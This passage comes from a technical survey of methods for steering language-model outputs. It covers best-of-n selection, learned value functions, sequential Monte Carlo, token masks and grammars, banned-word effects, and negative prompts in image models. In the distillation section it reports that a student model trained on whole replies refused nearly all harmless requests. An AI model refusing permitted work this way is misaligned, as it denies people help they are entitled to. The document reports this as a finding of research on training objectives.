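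This result comes from a single pair of prompts on a model from 2019, with short completions. But it shows that the error can remove nearly all of the intended meaning, even when both models in the formula are the same network.

### Choosing among finished replies

The simplest remedy is to score replies only once they are complete. In best-of-n selection, a program draws n replies from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest net score, r₊ − λr₋. In the two-step example with n = 4, at least one reply ends well 94% of the time, so bad endings fall to 6%. Of the selected replies, 15% start with A, close to the 17% under the tilted distribution.

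With two objectives, however, λ has a different effect than in the tilted distribution. In the earlier example with three possible replies, the reference model gives the harmful one half the time. The table compares the best of four drafts with the tilted distribution at β = 1 for this example.

| Reply | Best of 4, λ = 0.5 | Best of 4, λ = 2 | Best of 4, λ = 6 | Tilted, λ = 0.5 | Tilted, λ = 2 | Tilted, λ = 6 |
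|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful but harmful | 24% | 6% | 6% | 45% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Helpful and harmless | 76% | 76% | 76% | 44% | 68% | 80% |
| Evasive | 0.2% | 18% | 18% | 11% | 17% | 20% |

Selection uses only the ranking of the drafts, which changes only at λ = 1. Above that value, the evasive reply ranks higher than the harmful one, so raising λ from 2 to 6 has no effect. The remaining 6% is the chance that all four drafts are harmful, which only more drafts can reduce. With eight drafts, it falls to 0.4%. Real scores differ between drafts and between prompts, so averages change more smoothly, but the available drafts still limit what λ can achieve. This limit probably explains why Chittepu and colleagues, who chose among 20 replies, could not bring the average cost down to −5 with any weight.

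More drafts also bring diminishing returns. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use the known result that best-of-n moves the output from the reference model by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This limit is 0.64 for 4 drafts, 2.93 for 50 and 3.62 for 100, so doubling the number of drafts from 50 to 100 raises it by less than a quarter.

Best-of-n becomes impractical when acceptable texts are rare. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, consider a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, with c forbidden. A 20-letter text avoids c about once in 3,300 attempts, and a 100-letter text about once in 4 × 10^17. Rejection sampling, which accepts each complete draft with a probability proportional to its weight, samples exactly from the tilted distribution but has the same problem. A program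 that uses the exact value function to choose each letter needs only one attempt.

### Predicting the final score

The true value function is usually too expensive to compute, so developers train a network to estimate it. Mudgal and colleagues call theirs a prefix scorer. It reads an unfinished reply and predicts the final reward if the reference model were to complete it. They tried two ways of training it:

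- CD-FUDGE adjusts the prediction for every unfinished reply toward the reward that the finished reply received.
- CD-Q adjusts it toward the scorer's own average prediction one token later, and uses the actual reward only at the end.

During decoding, the program multiplies each candidate token's probability by exp(U/β), where U is the predicted average reward after that token. This solves Mudgal and colleagues' problem, which sets a reward and a KL penalty for each token separately. It does not give the tilted distribution over whole texts, because the exponential of the average reward differs from the average of the exponential weights.

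In the two-step example, a bad ending with a weight of 0.1 has a score of −2.3, so the average score is −2.07 after A and −0.23 after B. The exponentials of these averages are 0.13 and 0.79, so the model picks A 14% of the time instead of the correct 17%. With a weight of 0.01, it picks A 2% of the time instead of 11%. The penalty makes up almost all of the average score after A, so a strong penalty nearly eliminates A, even though one in ten of its endings is good.

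However, average scores let a developer train one scorer for each objective and change λ at any time, because the average of r₊ − λr₋ is the average of r₊ minus λ times the average of r₋. The expected exponential weight does not split this way, so an exact value function would generally need retraining for each λ.

Mudgal and colleagues also combined the scorer with best-of-n. Their blockwise version draws several continuations of up to 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats. They tested it with the smallest version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. When the reward was the length of the reply, using six candidates per block produced about the same length and KL divergence as choosing the best of 50 complete replies.

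The results were weaker for helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a larger PaLM 2 model. Token-by-token control improved the replies only a little. Blockwise control improved them substantially, but less than best-of-n did. The weaker results may be due to inaccurate scorers. Given pairs of complete replies, the scorers agreed with the human preference 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from.

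In one experiment, steering toward helpful and harmless replies also made them longer, so Mudgal and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the length score from the score used for steering. The replies then stayed close in length to the unsteered model's, but they won fewer comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining, which would not have been possible if they had built the weights into the model's training reward.

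### Small errors in the prediction add up

A learned value function is never exact, and Rohatgi and colleagues show how its errors can grow with the length of the text. In their example with three letters, *a*, *b* and *c*, suppose the value function correctly excludes *c* but overestimates every text that ends in *a* by 10%. The program then picks *a* 52.4% of the time, when it should pick *a* and *b* equally often. A text of 1,000 letters will have about 524 *a*'s instead of 500, or 1.5 standard deviations too many. At 10,000 letters, the excess is nearly five standard deviations, and almost all the program's texts are ones the correct distribution would hardly ever produce.

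A delayed estimate can be worse. If it leaves out only the most recent token, it is the same for every candidate token and doesn't affect the choice. The steered model then behaves exactly like the reference model, even though the estimate is never wrong by more than a modest factor.

Such an estimate can still show one step later that a choice was poor. Rohatgi and colleagues use this in a method called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. The chance of adding a token is proportional to its probability under the reference model times the estimated value of the text with that token added. The chance of deleting the last token is proportional to the estimated value of the current text. Deletion therefore becomes likely when the current text has a high estimated value but all its continuations have low ones.

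VGB can provably come as close as desired to the tilted distribution if the estimates are within a constant factor of the truth and the program knows the exact weight of complete texts. The number of steps in a run grows with the square of the text's length. Repeating runs until one produces a complete text raises the growth to the cube of the length, but a modification brings it back to the square. A text of 1,000 tokens could take on the order of a million steps.

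The practical version stops at the first complete text, which makes it faster but removes this guarantee. Rohatgi and colleagues used it with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from 2024, to write test cases for a Python function. Both VGB and token-by-token steering produced valid tests, so the experiment compared how close each came to producing them in the right proportions. The error in the distribution of lengths was 70 for VGB and 92 for token-by-token steering, a difference of about two standard errors. There was no clear difference in the types of test. The gains mostly required more computation.

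### Keeping many drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the proportions while the model is still writing. It works on a set of drafts in parallel:

1. The program adds a token to every draft.
2. It weights each draft by how much more or less common the draft should be than the sampling procedure made it.
3. It draws a new set of the same size from the current drafts, with probabilities proportional to these weights. Promising drafts may appear several times and poor ones disappear.
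4. It repeats these steps until all drafts are complete, and uses their actual scores for the final weights.

If the drafts are generated by token-by-token steering, the weight in step 2 can be the normaliser, which ordinary steering divides by and then discards. With 1,000 drafts in the two-step example, about 500 begin with A and 500 with B. The next normaliser is 0.19 for drafts that begin with A and 0.91 for those that begin with B. Resampling with these weights leaves about 173 drafts that begin with A and 827 that begin with B, which matches the proportions of the tilted distribution.

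However, a normaliser covers only the next token, so it cannot account for a penalty that comes much later. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adds a learned value function, called a twist. The ideal twist is the V of the exact formula, up to a constant. Even with a poor twist, the output approaches the tilted distribution as the number of drafts grows, because the final weights use the true score.

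The goal of one experiment was to get a small story-writing model to produce rare stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Developers do this when they search a model for hidden faults. Finding one such story by sampling from the unsteered model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. With enough drafts, resampling with the learned twists gave nearly exact samples. Using the twists to choose the tokens required far fewer drafts, and resampling then made no visible difference. Most of the benefit therefore came from predicting well how a partial story would turn out.

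Zhao and colleagues also measured how close twists alone, without resampling, bring the output to the target. In one test, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this", and the target was the tilted distribution for one-star reviews. The KL divergence from the output to the target was 0.55 with their own method of training twists, 1.01 with the earlier method FUDGE, and 1.04 when they trained the model itself with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. But PPO came closer to the target than their twists when the model had to fill in the text before a given continuation. There the divergence was 23.9 for their twists, 19.4 for PPO and 13.3 for another method that trains the model itself.

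Evidence from newer models suggests a moderate gain in accuracy. Chan and colleagues multiplied the predictions of Phi-4, a Microsoft model from 2024, under two prompts for the same word-sorting task. The better prompt alone gave 26.2% correct answers. Multiplying token by token also gave 26.2%, and sequential Monte Carlo with ten drafts gave 28.5%, though the margins of error of these last two figures overlap slightly. On multiple-choice questions, combining the prompts did worse than using the better one alone for all three models they tested.

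The running time depends mainly on the number of drafts. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote structured data, an answer took 0.3 seconds with one prompt, 1.9 seconds with token-by-token combination, 4.6 seconds with ten drafts and 19.5 seconds with 75. The approximation improved little beyond 10 to 25 drafts. Combining models with different vocabularies took longer, 76 to 155 seconds for ten drafts, because the program had to work byte by byte.

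### Beam search with a positive and a negative prompt

Tan and colleagues apply the whole-text view to a contrast between two prompts, one describing the response as having "excellent reasoning" and the other as having "wrong reasoning". To score an answer, they take the difference between its log-probabilities under the two prompts, multiply it by a weight, and add the answer's ordinary log-probability.

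Tan and colleagues' program extends 16 partial answers by a chunk of tokens, keeps the four with the highest average score per token, makes four copies of each and repeats. They derive the future correction, but the program does not compute it. The program scores each chunk once it is complete, so the score accounts for how each token affects the rest of the chunk, but the correction for all later text stays at 1. They prove a limit on the resulting error, but for long answers this limit is close to the largest possible error, so it guarantees little. The program also keeps only the highest-scoring answer, whereas sampling from the tilted distribution would produce a range of answers.

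These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B on tests of mathematics, programming and science:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 32.6 | 50.0 | 22.2 |
| Beam search without contrast | 57.0 | 70.7 | 24.7 |
| With contrast, weight 0.25 | 61.0 | 74.4 | 31.3 |
| With contrast, weight 0.7 | 64.0 | 73.2 | 23.5 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary sampling in mathematics and programming came from the search itself. The contrast added several points. Nearly tripling its weight helped in mathematics but removed the whole gain in science. A control experiment on the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B confirms that the meaning of the prompts matters. The model solved 39.8% of the mathematics problems without a contrast, 38.0% when the contrasting prompts mentioned only "control group one" and "control group two", and 50.9% when they described excellent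 and wrong reasoning.

The method took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary beam search, which took about twice as long as sampling. Giving ordinary beam search 24 partial answers instead of 16 raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score to 60.0%, still below both versions that use the contrast. The main comparison shows that the contrast helps a search, but not how much looking beyond single tokens contributes, because it does not include the same contrast applied token by token.

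### When looking ahead does harm

A correction for future tokens can also mislead if it comes from a model that is still learning. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) studies distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher on text the student generates. Developers can train the student to match either the teacher's distribution over complete replies or its prediction for each token separately.

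Strauss and colleagues prove that, at any moment in training, the whole-reply objective is equivalent to matching a tilted teacher token by token. The tilt multiplies the teacher's probability for each token by exp(−D), where D is the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's continuations after that token. This resembles a future correction, but it rewards agreement between student and teacher instead of quality. The student learns to prefer openings after which it already writes as the teacher would, even if the teacher would rarely choose those openings.

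Refusals are probably such openings, because they tend to continue in similar ways. When Strauss and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to match Qwen3-8B over complete replies, the student refused nearly all of a set of harmless requests, although the teacher refused only 17.5%. Students trained to match each token separately did not have this problem. The tilt disappears once the student's continuations match the teacher's, so both objectives have the same ideal solution. But a student that starts far from its teacher may learn to refuse long before their continuations match.

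## How can words or forms be forbidden outright, and what does that cost?

A hard constraint amounts to an infinite penalty weight λ. Every text that breaks the rule gets a probability of zero, and the tilted distribution becomes

p(y) = p0(y) / Z if y obeys the rule, and 0 otherwise.

If the reference model obeys a rule with probability Z without any steering, conditioning it on the rule gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the reference model is −log Z. This is the smallest divergence possible for any distribution that always obeys the rule. The less often the model already obeys the rule, the larger the divergence. It is 0.69 nats for a rule that the model obeys half the time and 4.6 nats for one that it obeys in one text out of a hundred.

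Rejection sampling draws from this distribution exactly but needs 1/Z drafts on average, so most programs enforce the rule while the model writes.

### Masks, automata and grammars

Before sampling each token, the program masks the forbidden ones by setting their logits to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a probability of zero. To find the tokens to mask, the program must keep track of which tokens can follow the text so far.

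For simple rules, an automaton determines which tokens to mask. It consists of a fixed set of states and a table of which characters lead from one state to another. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, used a rule that an answer must have exactly four letters. An automaton for this rule only has to count letters. After three letters, the mask removes every token that would add two or more. After four, the model can only close the answer.

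Formats such as JSON, a common notation for passing data between programs, need more than this because every opening bracket requires a closing one and brackets can be nested to any depth. A developer describes such a format with a grammar, and a parser removes any token that would make it impossible to continue the text grammatically.

Requiring a word is harder than banning one, because the model can always postpone it. A mask can keep the text from ending until the word appears, but it cannot make the word fit. *NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020) uses a search instead. The developer writes a logical formula, for example ("dog" or "dogs") and ("run" or "ran") and not "cat". The program keeps several drafts, drops any that can no longer satisfy the formula, and ranks the rest by probability and by how much of the formula they satisfy. The method improved the output on four tasks.

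Masks can also be slow. Programs can prepare them in advance for many grammars, but other rules require a separate check of each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) avoid most of these checks in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. Their program draws a token from the unmasked model and tests it. If the token is illegal, the program removes it and draws again. This produces the same distribution as a mask. On more than 400 text patterns, generating a string took 0.13 seconds this way and 6.9 seconds with a full mask. The program usually tested only two or three tokens per step, because the model's most likely tokens were mostly legal.

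### A word is not a token

Suppose a developer wants to ban the word "red" and masks the token for "red" with a space in front. The model can still write "Red" at the start of a sentence, or build the word from the pieces " re" and "d". Masking " re" as well would prevent the second workaround, but it would also block some ways of building "rebuild" and "reheat" from tokens.

An automaton that reads characters can ban the word "red" however it is split into tokens. It tracks whether the current word so far is "r", "re" or "red", and after "red" it allows only another letter. But the mask must allow "red" at first, because the word could become "reduce", so a model that was going to write "a red car" then has to turn "red" into some longer word. Lipkin and colleagues give a similar example in which no word may have more than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr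 fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it has no good way to continue.

Backtracking can ban a word without blocking its first token everywhere. The program lets the model finish a word, then checks it against the list of banned words. If the word is on the list, the program deletes it, blocks its first token at that position, and lets the model try again.

Candussio and colleagues compared token masks with backtracking, which bans nothing in advance, in Taboo games using 194 Italian cards. Each card has a target word to describe and a list of forbidden words. Words with the same root as a forbidden word also broke the rules, so the mask banned every token that began with a forbidden root or formed the beginning of one. It removed an average of 469 tokens per card from a vocabulary of 262,145. It removed 2,171 for a card that forbade "per la miseria", an exclamation that contains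 the Italian words for "for" and "the". One of these tokens was "larghezza" ("width"), which begins with "la".

The table shows the percentage of descriptions that kept to the rules.

| Model | No rule given | Instruction | Token mask | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | 34.0 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 |

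Both kinds of ban almost eliminated the forbidden words, but with reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b did better with a plain instruction. Most of the remaining failures were descriptions that contained the target word, which Taboo forbids but which was not on the ban list. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b named the target in 12.9% of descriptions with no rule and in 17.5% under either ban. Banning the most natural words shifts their probability to the next most natural ones, which here included the target.

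### What replaces the forbidden words

The replacement was often a paraphrase, and some paraphrases were good. People guessed the target from 38% of the descriptions written under a ban and 23% of those written under an instruction, compared with 85% to 95% of those written by other people. Candussio and colleagues suggest that instructed models became too cautious and gave too little information. But the difference between the ban and the instruction could be due to chance, since each group had only about 60 guesses.

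Other replacements were worse. About 6% of the descriptions written under a ban switched to another language, which the instructed models never did. Others were fluent but wrong, such as Gemma's description of semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear or light rain. The researchers also tried pushing the network's internal state away from the forbidden concepts. Only 56% of the resulting descriptions followed the rules, and 45% switched language.

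A ban can lower accuracy even when the mask allows suitable synonyms. Nguyen and colleagues prompted four small Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but masked both words and allowed only ten alternatives, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, for example from 92.6% to 83.4% for Qwen3-4B. The prompt still specified the banned labels, so any answer the models could give departed from their instructions.

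*Antislop* (2025), a method for removing overused words and phrases, offers a compromise. When a listed phrase appears, the method backtracks and lowers the phrase's probability by an amount that depends on a strength setting. At a strength of 1, the ban is absolute. Lower settings are again a finite penalty, which works because a listed word is sometimes the right one. At 0.2, a model that has begun "The art of" may write "Tapestry" a second time if no other token is likely enough to pass the plausibility cutoff, and the program then lets the word stand. At 0.4, the method suppressed the listed phrases 90% of the time in ordinary writing but still allowed them when the user explicitly asked for them.

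### How a mask distorts what remains

A mask allows a token if even one legal continuation exists, however unlikely that continuation is. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, illustrate this with a grammar for five-digit binary strings. The grammar allows all 16 strings that begin with 1, but only 00000 among those that begin with 0.

Suppose the model assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 at every step. The 17 legal strings should then be equally common. But the mask removes nothing at the first step, so half of the strings begin with 0, and all of those must become 00000. As *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) points out, this string gets a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

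The same thing happened with a real model. When Park and colleagues prompted Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, its output did so about 90% of the time without the grammar's mask, but only 30% of the time with it.

The missing quantity is the future correction, which for a hard constraint is the probability that the unsteered model would finish the text legally. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, learns it from earlier samples:

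1. It begins with an estimate of 1 for every partial text that can still become legal, which is the same as an ordinary mask.
2. After each sample, it adds up the probability that the mask removed along the way.
3. It lowers its estimates for the partial texts in that sample accordingly, and uses the new estimates for the next one.

In the example with equal probabilities, a single sample of 00000 is enough. At each of the four steps after the first 0, the mask removed half the probability, so the estimate for a text that begins with 0 falls to 1/16, while the estimate for 1 stays at 1. The next string therefore begins with 0 with probability (1/16) / (1 + 1/16) = 1/17.

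ASAp takes much longer on real grammars. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems. By their measure of squared error, ASAp ended 45% closer than the mask to the correct distribution on programs that edit strings and 57% closer on formulas for binary numbers, but slightly further away on six parsing problems. In some cases, 2,000 samples brought hardly any improvement. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp has to encounter each error before it can correct for it, and that the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

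Restoring the model's own proportions does not always increase the number of correct answers. On one string problem, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 under the mask. On another, ASAp had 69 correct samples and the mask had 363, because the mask's distortion happened to favour a correct answer. Restoring the proportions can only help if the model gives right answers more probability than wrong ones.

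### Corrections with several drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo weights and redraws a set of parallel drafts, and does not need thousands of earlier samples. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) combined it with masks in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. A grammar mask limits the choice of tokens at each step. The total probability of the legal tokens, which is the step's normaliser, becomes part of the draft's weight.

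The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every token. In the four tasks, these checks simulated a plan, tested whether a partial molecule was valid, ran unfinished Python code, and looked up whether a database table had the columns a query named. The models were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, or 70 billion for the Python task, and the weighted methods used ten drafts. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy, except for molecules, where they measure resemblance to known drugs.

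| Task | No constraint | Grammar mask | Mask with weights | Weights, slow checks and redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning goals | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.419 |
| Molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.577 |
| Database queries | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.620 |
| Python for data science | 0.213 | – | – | 0.407 |

Correcting the mask's proportions added at most 0.04. Loula and colleagues suggest that masks distort code and other formal notation less than they distort ordinary prose. Most of the improvement came from the slow checks and from redrawing the drafts, so for these tasks a better rule mattered more than applying the grammar without bias.

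Lipkin and colleagues' fast sampler lacks the weight that this method needs, because it never adds up the probability of all the legal tokens. They therefore estimate it. After finding a legal token, the program keeps drawing until it finds a second one. It then computes

(1 − probability of the tokens rejected before the first legal one) / (1 + total number of rejected tokens).

Suppose an illegal token has a probability of 0.6 and a legal one 0.4. The formula gives 0.2 in 60% of cases, 0.5 in 24% and 1 in 16%. Single estimates are poor, but their average is exactly 0.4, the true probability of the legal token, and sequential Monte Carlo only requires the average to be right.

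With five drafts, this raised the share of valid JSON documents from 78% to 90% and the share of correct planning goals from 18% to 53%. Drawing ten unconstrained drafts and discarding the invalid ones reached 85% and 21%, so having several drafts to choose from explains only part of the gain. Weights brought no improvement on molecules and text patterns, where the rule already detected whether a partial text had any valid continuation and so prevented dead ends. The JSON documents took 10.5 seconds each, compared with 3.8 seconds for one constrained draft.

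Researchers have since looked for corrections that need less compute. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) repeatedly rewrites parts of a finished draft. Princis et al. (2025), in *TreeCoder*, note that this can converge quickly on structured tasks, while sequential Monte Carlo runs well in parallel but needs more memory. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model to fit the grammar, so that greedy decoding under a mask works better. This raised scores by 9.8 points on average without adding compute when the model runs. On two of three tasks, it did at least as well as sampling corrections that generate ten times as much text.

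### Do format rules harm reasoning?

Studies from 2024 onward found that models solve fewer problems when they must reason inside a format such as JSON, and many researchers blamed the mask. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the mask from the request for the format. They gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and required answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. These are the averages:

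| Condition | Correct answers | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | 61.5% | – |
| Format requested in the prompt | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced by a mask | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Most of the loss came from the request for a format alone. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it without the mask. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass raised accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Reasoning before the formatted answer raised accuracy more on average but lowered it in 11 comparisons.

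Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that a suitable mask cannot reduce accuracy. They fix the prompt, the reasoning and one correct answer that the rule allows. At each step, the mask divides the probability of the correct next token by the total probability of the legal tokens. That total is at most 1, so the probability of the correct answer cannot fall.

Mixtral's fall from 90% to 30% is consistent with this. The grammar ruled out most of the strings that would have satisfied the prompt, such as those of other lengths. Each of the eight allowed strings ending in 1 became more likely, but 00000 gained far more. The proof shows only that a mask will not make the right answer less likely, so wrong answers that fit the format can become more likely too. The proof also does not cover masks that change the reasoning.

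In tests on eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that masks matched or improved accuracy whenever the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. The largest gains came from rules that included facts about the answer. When Llama3-8B had to join the last letters of four names, enforcing the format left its accuracy at 53.6%, and requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the rule made it add the missing letter.

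Lee and colleagues attribute only a small loss to the mask, but they scored answers differently from Nguyen and colleagues, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it did not follow the format, even if the only fault was a Markdown wrapper around correct JSON. Gemma2-9B therefore scored 0% on arithmetic problems in JSON without a mask and 86.7% with one. Lee and colleagues accepted any answer they could recover from the text, so better formatting earned no credit. For a developer whose software rejects malformed replies, the results of Nguyen and colleagues are the better guide.

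The problem had mostly disappeared in the newest models that Lee and colleagues tested. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on average when the prompt requested a format. But when a mask forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". The older GPT-5 nano had no such drop. Lee and colleagues think that the newer model's training in structured output covered only JSON.

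### Which goals can be hard constraints?

A goal can become a hard constraint if a program can check whether a text meets it. Word lists, lengths, number ranges, data formats, column names and the validity of a molecule all qualify. The constraint is easiest to enforce if the program can also check unfinished text.

Checking for particular words can't reliably detect harm or a bad tone. The same sentence about a drug dose may help a nurse and endanger someone else, and a reply can be rude without containing a rude word. A developer can instead ban every text that a classifier scores above some threshold, but classifiers make mistakes. The ban blocks a harmless reply that scores just above the threshold, however useful it is, and leaves a harmful one just below it unpenalized. A weighted score suits such goals better because a large benefit can outweigh a small or doubtful fault.

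Loula and colleagues combine hard constraints with weighted preferences by multiplying the model's probability for a text by one factor for each goal. The factor for a hard constraint can only be 0 or 1, while the factor for a weighted preference can be any positive value. The preferences therefore only affect how probability is divided among the texts that the hard constraints allow.

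## What is lost because text is made of discrete tokens?

Negative prompts are standard in image generators but not in language models, although both can use nearly the same formula. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each of about 20 or more steps. At each step, the network predicts a long list of numbers that describe how the picture should change. Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, give the version with a negative prompt as

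u = u_neg + γ (u_pos − u_neg),

where u_pos and u_neg are the predictions under the two prompts and γ is the guidance weight. The program applies the result directly to the picture, so a slightly larger γ moves the picture slightly further. If one step goes a little wrong, later steps can correct it. A language model's numbers must instead end in one choice from a fixed list. There is no token halfway between "hot" and "cold", and ordinary decoding never revises a token.

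Image generators also especially need negative prompts because they handle the word "without" badly. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion almost always draws a mustache when the prompt asks for a gentleman without one. The usual remedy is to put "A mustache" in a negative prompt.

Discrete tokens alone do not explain why text models seldom use guidance. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that image generators that also write discrete tokens one at a time depend heavily on it. Without guidance, greedy decoding produced pictures of nearly one colour. Large areas of many pictures are plain, so the most likely next token is often a repeat of the last one, whatever the prompt. Guidance weakens this tendency to repeat and brings out the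 detail that the prompt adds. Text has fewer such repeats, which may be why language models work without guidance.

Generating an image token by token brings some of the same difficulties as generating text. Xu, Blaschko and Tiulpin (2025) found in *SoftCFG* that the gap between the two predictions shrinks as tokens accumulate, so guidance fades. Raising the guidance weight to compensate can distort the image. In one example, the word "banana" in the prompt turned an elephant's tusk into a banana.

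### Why a small change can do nothing or flip the output

Suppose an unwanted token leads the best alternative by 3 logits, and each unit of the penalty weight λ reduces that lead by 2. With only these two tokens to choose from, the results are as follows.

| λ | Remaining lead | Probability of the unwanted token | Greedy decoding writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 95% | Unwanted |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | Unwanted |
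| 1.4 | 0.2 | 55% | Unwanted |
| 1.6 | −0.2 | 45% | Alternative |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | Alternative |
| 3 | −3 | 5% | Alternative |

Under greedy decoding, doubling λ from 0.7 to 1.4 has no effect, but raising it from 1.4 to 1.6 replaces the token because the choice switches at 1.5. Raising λ further does not change this choice again. Every later token depends on the new one, so the rest of the reply can change too.

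With sampling, the probability of each token changes smoothly as the weight changes, but a single reply still contains either one token or the other. Averages over many replies or long texts also change smoothly, because the top token's lead over the runner-up varies from position to position, so the top token changes at different weights.

Images can change abruptly too, because some features, such as a mustache, are either present or absent. Koulischer and colleagues cite evidence that diffusion models settle such features during a few short periods of generation. Even then, the image passes through intermediate states that the next step can adjust.

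### Why a constant negative weight misfires in images

Let P(x) be the probability that a picture x contains the unwanted feature. According to Koulischer and colleagues, ordinary negative prompting implies a target distribution proportional to

p(x) / P(x)^λ.

This formula keeps increasing a picture's weight as the picture becomes less like the unwanted one. If P is 1% for one picture and 0.01% for another, neither is likely to have a mustache, but at λ = 1 the formula favours the second by a factor of 100. It can therefore have a very strong effect where there is nothing to avoid. Guidance in text inflates the probability of rare tokens for the same reason.

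Dynamic Negative Guidance aims for p(x) (1 − P(x)) instead, which favours the second picture by only about 1%. The gradient of log(1 − P), which gives the direction of the push, equals the gradient of log P multiplied by −P / (1 − P). The negative weight is therefore

λ₀ × P / (1 − P),

where λ₀ sets the overall strength. With λ₀ = 1, the weight is 0.01 when P is 1%, 1 when P is 50% and 9 when P is 90%.

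The program estimates P without a separate classifier. It starts from a low value and updates it after each step:

new P = old P × (probability of the step under the unwanted prediction) / (its probability under the ordinary prediction).

P rises when the unwanted prediction fits the latest step better than the ordinary prediction does. Koulischer and colleagues also damp these updates and keep P within fixed limits.

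They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, by generating pictures from every class except one. At settings that let through the fewest forbidden pictures, it preserved image quality and the balance of the other classes better than a constant weight did. Tests with Stable Diffusion 2 used only five prompts. Both methods could remove the egg from an English breakfast. When the negative prompt was an unrelated city skyline, the dynamic weight fell to zero, while the constant weight altered details such as a tea cup. They did not measure how reliably the unwanted objects disappeared.

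The timing of a negative prompt also matters. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes earlier findings that, for images, a negative prompt applied only in the first steps can introduce the unwanted feature, one applied in the middle steps can remove it, and one applied only at the end does little.

Fast image models, which take one to eight steps, have few chances to correct an image. Guo and Du applied guidance, with "lake" as the negative prompt, to a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The lake stayed in the winter landscape, and the colours became oversaturated. The number of steps may not be the only cause, because developers had trained this model to run without guidance.

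Negative prompts remain unreliable in newer image models. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods often failed to remove a concept or made the picture worse. Its method splits the negative prompt's signal into a part that points the same way as the wanted prompt's signal and a part at right angles to it, and subtracts only the second. This protects what the two prompts share, much as a matched expert does in DExperts. The method beat the next-best one by about 19% in human preference scores.

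### What a dynamic weight would look like in text

The same reasoning gives a rule for text. Let P be the probability that the finished text will be unwanted, given the tokens so far. The ordinary prediction p0 is then a mixture of the next-token probabilities in acceptable and unwanted texts:

p0(v) = (1 − P) p_ok(v) + P p_neg(v).

Solving for the acceptable part gives

p_ok(v) = (p0(v) − P p_neg(v)) / (1 − P).

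The program would subtract probabilities instead of logits, in proportion to the current risk. After writing token v, it would multiply P by p_neg(v) / p0(v). The table applies this rule to the three-token example of guidance, with the positive prompt's prediction as p0.

| Token | p0 | p_neg | P = 1% | P = 10% | P = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 60% | 30% | 60% | 63% | 90% |
| Unwanted | 39% | 69.99% | 39% | 36% | 8% |
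| Stray | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The stray token never dominates, whereas guidance at γ = 3 gave it a 98% share. If P is 10%, it falls to 5% when the program writes the wanted token and rises to 18% when it writes the unwanted one. At a P of about 56%, the penalty reduces the unwanted token's share to zero.

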